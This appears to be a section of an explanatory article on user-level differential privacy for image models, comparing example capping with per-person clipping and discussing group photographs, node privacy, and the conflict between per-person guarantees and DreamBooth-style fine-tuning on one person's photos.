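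Capping forces a choice between more noise and less data when a few people have far more images than the rest. Suppose 8,000 people have 10 images each and 2,000 have 60. A cap of 60 keeps every image, but the noise must be large enough to hide 60 images from one person, even though most people contribute only 10, and the relative noise rises to 0.13%. A cap of 10 brings it back to 0.042% but discards half the images. With per-person clipping, someone with 60 images has no more influence than someone with 10, so the developer doesn't need to discard any.

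### Small batches and experiments on language models

Actual training uses small random batches, so plain group privacy overstates the risk. If a batch contains 1,000 of the 200,000 images on average, each image has a 0.5% chance of entering it. The batch contains none of a given person's 20 images about 90% of the time, one about 9% of the time, and two or more about 0.4% of the time. Noise large enough to hide all 20 images at every step is therefore far more than necessary.

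*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) calculates the privacy loss for this case exactly. It treats the outcome of a step as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each number of the person's images that the batch might contain. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, raising the cap then hardly affects ε, provided the batch size and the number of steps stay the same. In the example, a cap of 1 gives a dataset of 10,000 images, so a batch of 1,000 contains 0.1 images of each person on average. Raising the cap to 20 allows 20 times as many images of each person but also makes the dataset 20 times larger, so the average stays at 0.1. By default, the method sets the cap at the median number of examples per person.

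In the same study, Charles and colleagues compared capping with per-person clipping on language models with hundreds of millions of parameters and datasets with hundreds of thousands of users. Capping did better in some settings, but per-person clipping did better when each user had diverse examples. This agrees with the averaging argument above, since the random parts of diverse examples cancel. Ponomareva and colleagues add that the advantage of per-person clipping is largest when ε is small and computing power is plentiful.

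*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) also compares methods for protecting users. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, summarize both studies as showing that treating each user's data as a single example generally works better than sampling individual examples. But all of this evidence comes from text, and Charles and colleagues used datasets with more than ten times as many users as there are people in CelebA's training set.

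### A face-recognition network trained per person

Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, used a form of per-person clipping on pictures of faces. Their network turns a photograph into an embedding of 128 numbers, not a new image, and two photographs of the same person should get similar embeddings.

The network learns to tell people apart by sorting the training faces by identity, which requires an output for every person. With 10 million people, the output layer would have 1.28 billion weights, all of which would need privacy noise. Xu and colleagues therefore build a small temporary output layer in each training round and discard it afterwards. They also put people into random groups of 32, because a network can't learn to distinguish people if it sees photographs of only one person. Each group trains its own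 copy of the network, and the method clips each copy's change to the weights. Each person belongs to only one group per round, so the guarantee still applies per person. A diffusion model would need neither the temporary layer nor the groups, because its loss for one photograph doesn't depend on photographs of other people.

The main experiment used 9,047 computer-generated identities with 72 images each and a network of 23.8 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. When it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 non-matching pairs, the network recognized 75.5% of matching pairs without privacy noise and 72.4% with it.

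The reported budget for the second figure, ε = 3.90 at δ = 10⁻⁷, is for a hypothetical run with 10 million people. The actual run used 2,048 people per round and a noise multiplier of 0.02. One round alone has a μ of at least 50 for anyone who takes part in it, which is effectively no protection. The extrapolation multiplies both numbers by 64, to about 131,000 people per round and a noise multiplier of 1.28. The ratio of noise to people stays the same, so the researchers assume that accuracy would not fall.

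This assumption is reasonable, and the paper cites earlier work that supports it. But the result concerns a company with millions of users, and a research dataset with 9,000 people cannot give the same guarantee. The paper estimates that even with 3 million people, a single-digit ε would require about 98,000 people in every round.

Training fewer weights helped less here than it did for large diffusion models. When Xu and colleagues froze about a third of the network, accuracy was worse at small and moderate noise levels and better only under heavy noise.

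### The photographer and the people in the picture

Both methods need a list of the people each image belongs to. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that "user" can mean either the person who created an image or anyone who appears in it.

Creators are easy to identify from account records, but protecting them does not fully protect the people they photograph. Suppose five friends have each uploaded pictures of the same woman, and each account has a guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Her guarantee is then the weaker one that applies to a group of five accounts, so a membership test with a 1% false positive rate could detect her pictures up to 16% of the time, compared with 2% if they were all in one account.

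Protecting everyone who appears in a picture is closer to what most people would want, but it requires identifying them. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that this can be technically difficult or even impossible, and that sorting pictures by face recognition raises privacy concerns of its own. To protect people from its image generator this way, a photo service would have to build a biometric index of everyone in its customers' pictures, including people who never signed up. Face recognition would also miss people who are not in a picture but whose homes are.

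Mistakes in the sorting weaken the guarantee by different amounts. If the software splits a woman's pictures among three supposed people, she counts as three privacy units and her μ triples. If it groups her pictures with her sister's, removing hers changes the contents of one unit without removing it. That unit's clipped gradient can then change by up to 2C instead of C, so μ at most doubles. A cautious developer might therefore merge people in doubtful cases, though this leaves fewer units and more relative noise.

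### Group photographs

The proof for per-person clipping assumes that removing one person's images changes only one clipped gradient. This assumption fails when several people appear in the same image. A wedding photograph of 50 people would contribute to the average gradient of each of them, so removing the bride's pictures would change up to 50 clipped gradients.

Ganesh and colleagues deal with this by selecting the training data so that no one appears in more than k examples. They then run DP-SGD on the selected examples and calculate the privacy guarantee for a group of k examples. They illustrate the selection with five emails among four people: (1) A and B; (2) A, B and C; (3) B and D; (4) B and C; and (5) C and D. With k = 2, one valid selection is emails 1, 4 and 5. No selection can be larger, because B appears in four of the five emails and at most two of those can stay.

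When each example has one owner, it is trivial to cap each person's examples separately. When examples are shared, finding the largest set that keeps everyone within the limit is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ganesh and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which adds an example only if everyone stays within the limit. They tested it on an artificial classification task and on training a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The greedy algorithm was competitive with more elaborate versions in most settings.

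The greedy algorithm favours examples that belong to few people. With photographs, it would keep portraits and discard group pictures, so a generator trained on the selection would probably be worse at drawing groups. The researchers also tried variants that reduce this bias, and another variant that can select the same example more than once. Repeats make the training set larger and people's contributions more even, which lowers the relative noise but can introduce another bias.

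The algorithm also has to process examples one at a time, which is slow for a large photo service. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a parallel version by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. In each round, each person still below the limit proposes their preferred examples, and the algorithm selects an example only if everyone it belongs to proposes it.

### What the guarantee for shared images leaves out

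Ganesh and colleagues call their guarantee fixed-graph differential privacy. It compares two datasets that link the same people to the same examples but may differ in the contents of every example linked to one person. For photographs, the model must be nearly the same even if someone replaces every picture of one particular woman with something else.

This definition protects what a person's pictures show, but it does not require the model to hide who appears with her or that she is in the dataset at all. In some medical collections, being in the dataset is the sensitive fact. A stronger definition, node privacy, compares the dataset with one that lacks the person and all her examples.

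Node privacy is difficult to achieve because removing one person can change which pictures of other people the algorithm selects. If Alice is removed, Bob may have room for another picture with Carol, which may take Carol's last place and push out a picture of her with Dave. Ganesh and colleagues think it quite unlikely that anyone could exploit this in realistic datasets, since the selection doesn't depend on what the examples contain, but they leave the question open.

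The proof requires the selection to ignore the contents. This is easy for email, where the sender and recipients are listed separately from the text. For photographs, the list of people may come from face recognition. Replacing someone's pictures could then change the list, so the fixed-graph proof no longer applies directly. Ganesh and colleagues suggest additional assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of images per person, or going back to a single owner for each image.

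### Image generators with a per-person guarantee

Most research on private image generation protects single images, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. This research includes the diffusion experiments of Dockhorn, Ghalebikesabi, Liu, Tsai and their colleagues. Ponomareva and colleagues also list methods for federated learning, in which training data stays on users' devices. The only image generator on that list with a per-person guarantee is a GAN that Augenstein and colleagues published in 2020.

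Per-person clipping is compatible with the diffusion loss, but datasets such as CelebA contain too few people to keep the relative noise low. A developer with photographs from several million consenting users would have a much better chance, though no published diffusion result shows what image quality to expect.

Private Evolution is easier to adapt. In this method, each sensitive image votes for the generated picture most similar to it. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest scaling down each person's votes so that the squares of their totals for each picture add up to at most 1. If all 20 of a person's images vote for the same picture, it gets one vote in total, and if they vote for 20 different pictures, each gets 1/√20, or about 0.22, of a vote.

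The noise can then stay the same as for the per-image guarantee, but there are fewer votes to outweigh it. In the example with 10,000 people, the total falls from 200,000 votes to between 10,000 and about 45,000. A person keeps more votes when their photographs differ from one another.

### Fine-tuning on one person's photographs

DreamBooth fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a few photographs of one subject so that a user can generate new pictures of that subject from a prompt. When the subject is a person, this purpose conflicts directly with a per-person guarantee. *IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 868,000 LoRA models trained in a single month on one cloud service.

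The guarantee would require the model fine-tuned on Anna's photographs to be nearly indistinguishable from one fine-tuned without them. Suppose face-recognition software matches a generated picture to Anna 90% of the time after fine-tuning, and one time in 10,000 without her photographs. Ignoring δ, the definition then requires

ε ≥ ln(0.9 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1

On the Gaussian curve, the same two rates give μ ≈ 5.0, well above the value of 3 that Dong and colleagues consider basically non-private. This estimate uses the evidence from only one picture. A model trained without Anna would be far less likely to produce 90 matches in 100 pictures, so the true ε of a working DreamBooth model must be much higher. A better training method can't avoid this conflict, because a model that satisfies a strict per-person guarantee can't draw Anna reliably.

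Ponomareva and colleagues make the same argument about synthetic data for a single user. Under a per-person guarantee, the data generated for one user has to be nearly indistinguishable from the data generated for any other. They describe an alternative, which is to privately generate an invented user's profile and then create data for it. This could produce a realistic photo album of someone who doesn't exist, which may be useful for testing software but not for making a customer's avatar.

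A per-image guarantee would at least let the model learn what Anna's photographs have in common, but five photographs are too few to outweigh the noise. With ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, even a single training step needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.5C for every weight. If fine-tuning changes all 890 million weights of Stable Diffusion, the noise vector is about 15,000C long, while the sum of five gradients, each clipped to length C, is at most 5C long.

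Anna may not need protection from her own model if she alone controls it. The risk that Dai and colleagues address comes from the pictures she publishes, which strangers could link to her real identity with face-recognition software. Their method, IDDM, tries to make such links harder while keeping the pictures useful. It splits the user's photographs into two sets and repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the first set.
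2. Change the pixels of the second set slightly, so that the photographs remain suitable for training but lead to pictures that face-recognition networks match less well to the user.
3. Continue fine-tuning on the changed photographs.

A setting controls how much of the second step goes into hiding the user's identity. Dai and colleagues report that IDDM consistently reduced matches across several datasets and recognition systems while keeping image quality comparable to ordinary DreamBooth. They do not claim differential privacy for it. The attacker in their tests has only the published pictures, not the model or the original photographs. A friend might still recognize the user, and a recognition system that relies on different facial features might still find a match.

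A formal guarantee for published pictures would face the same conflict. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues define one that compares the pictures a trained generator produces from two different people's photographs. They distinguish it from per-person protection during training. With a small ε, the generated pictures would have to look nearly the same for both people.
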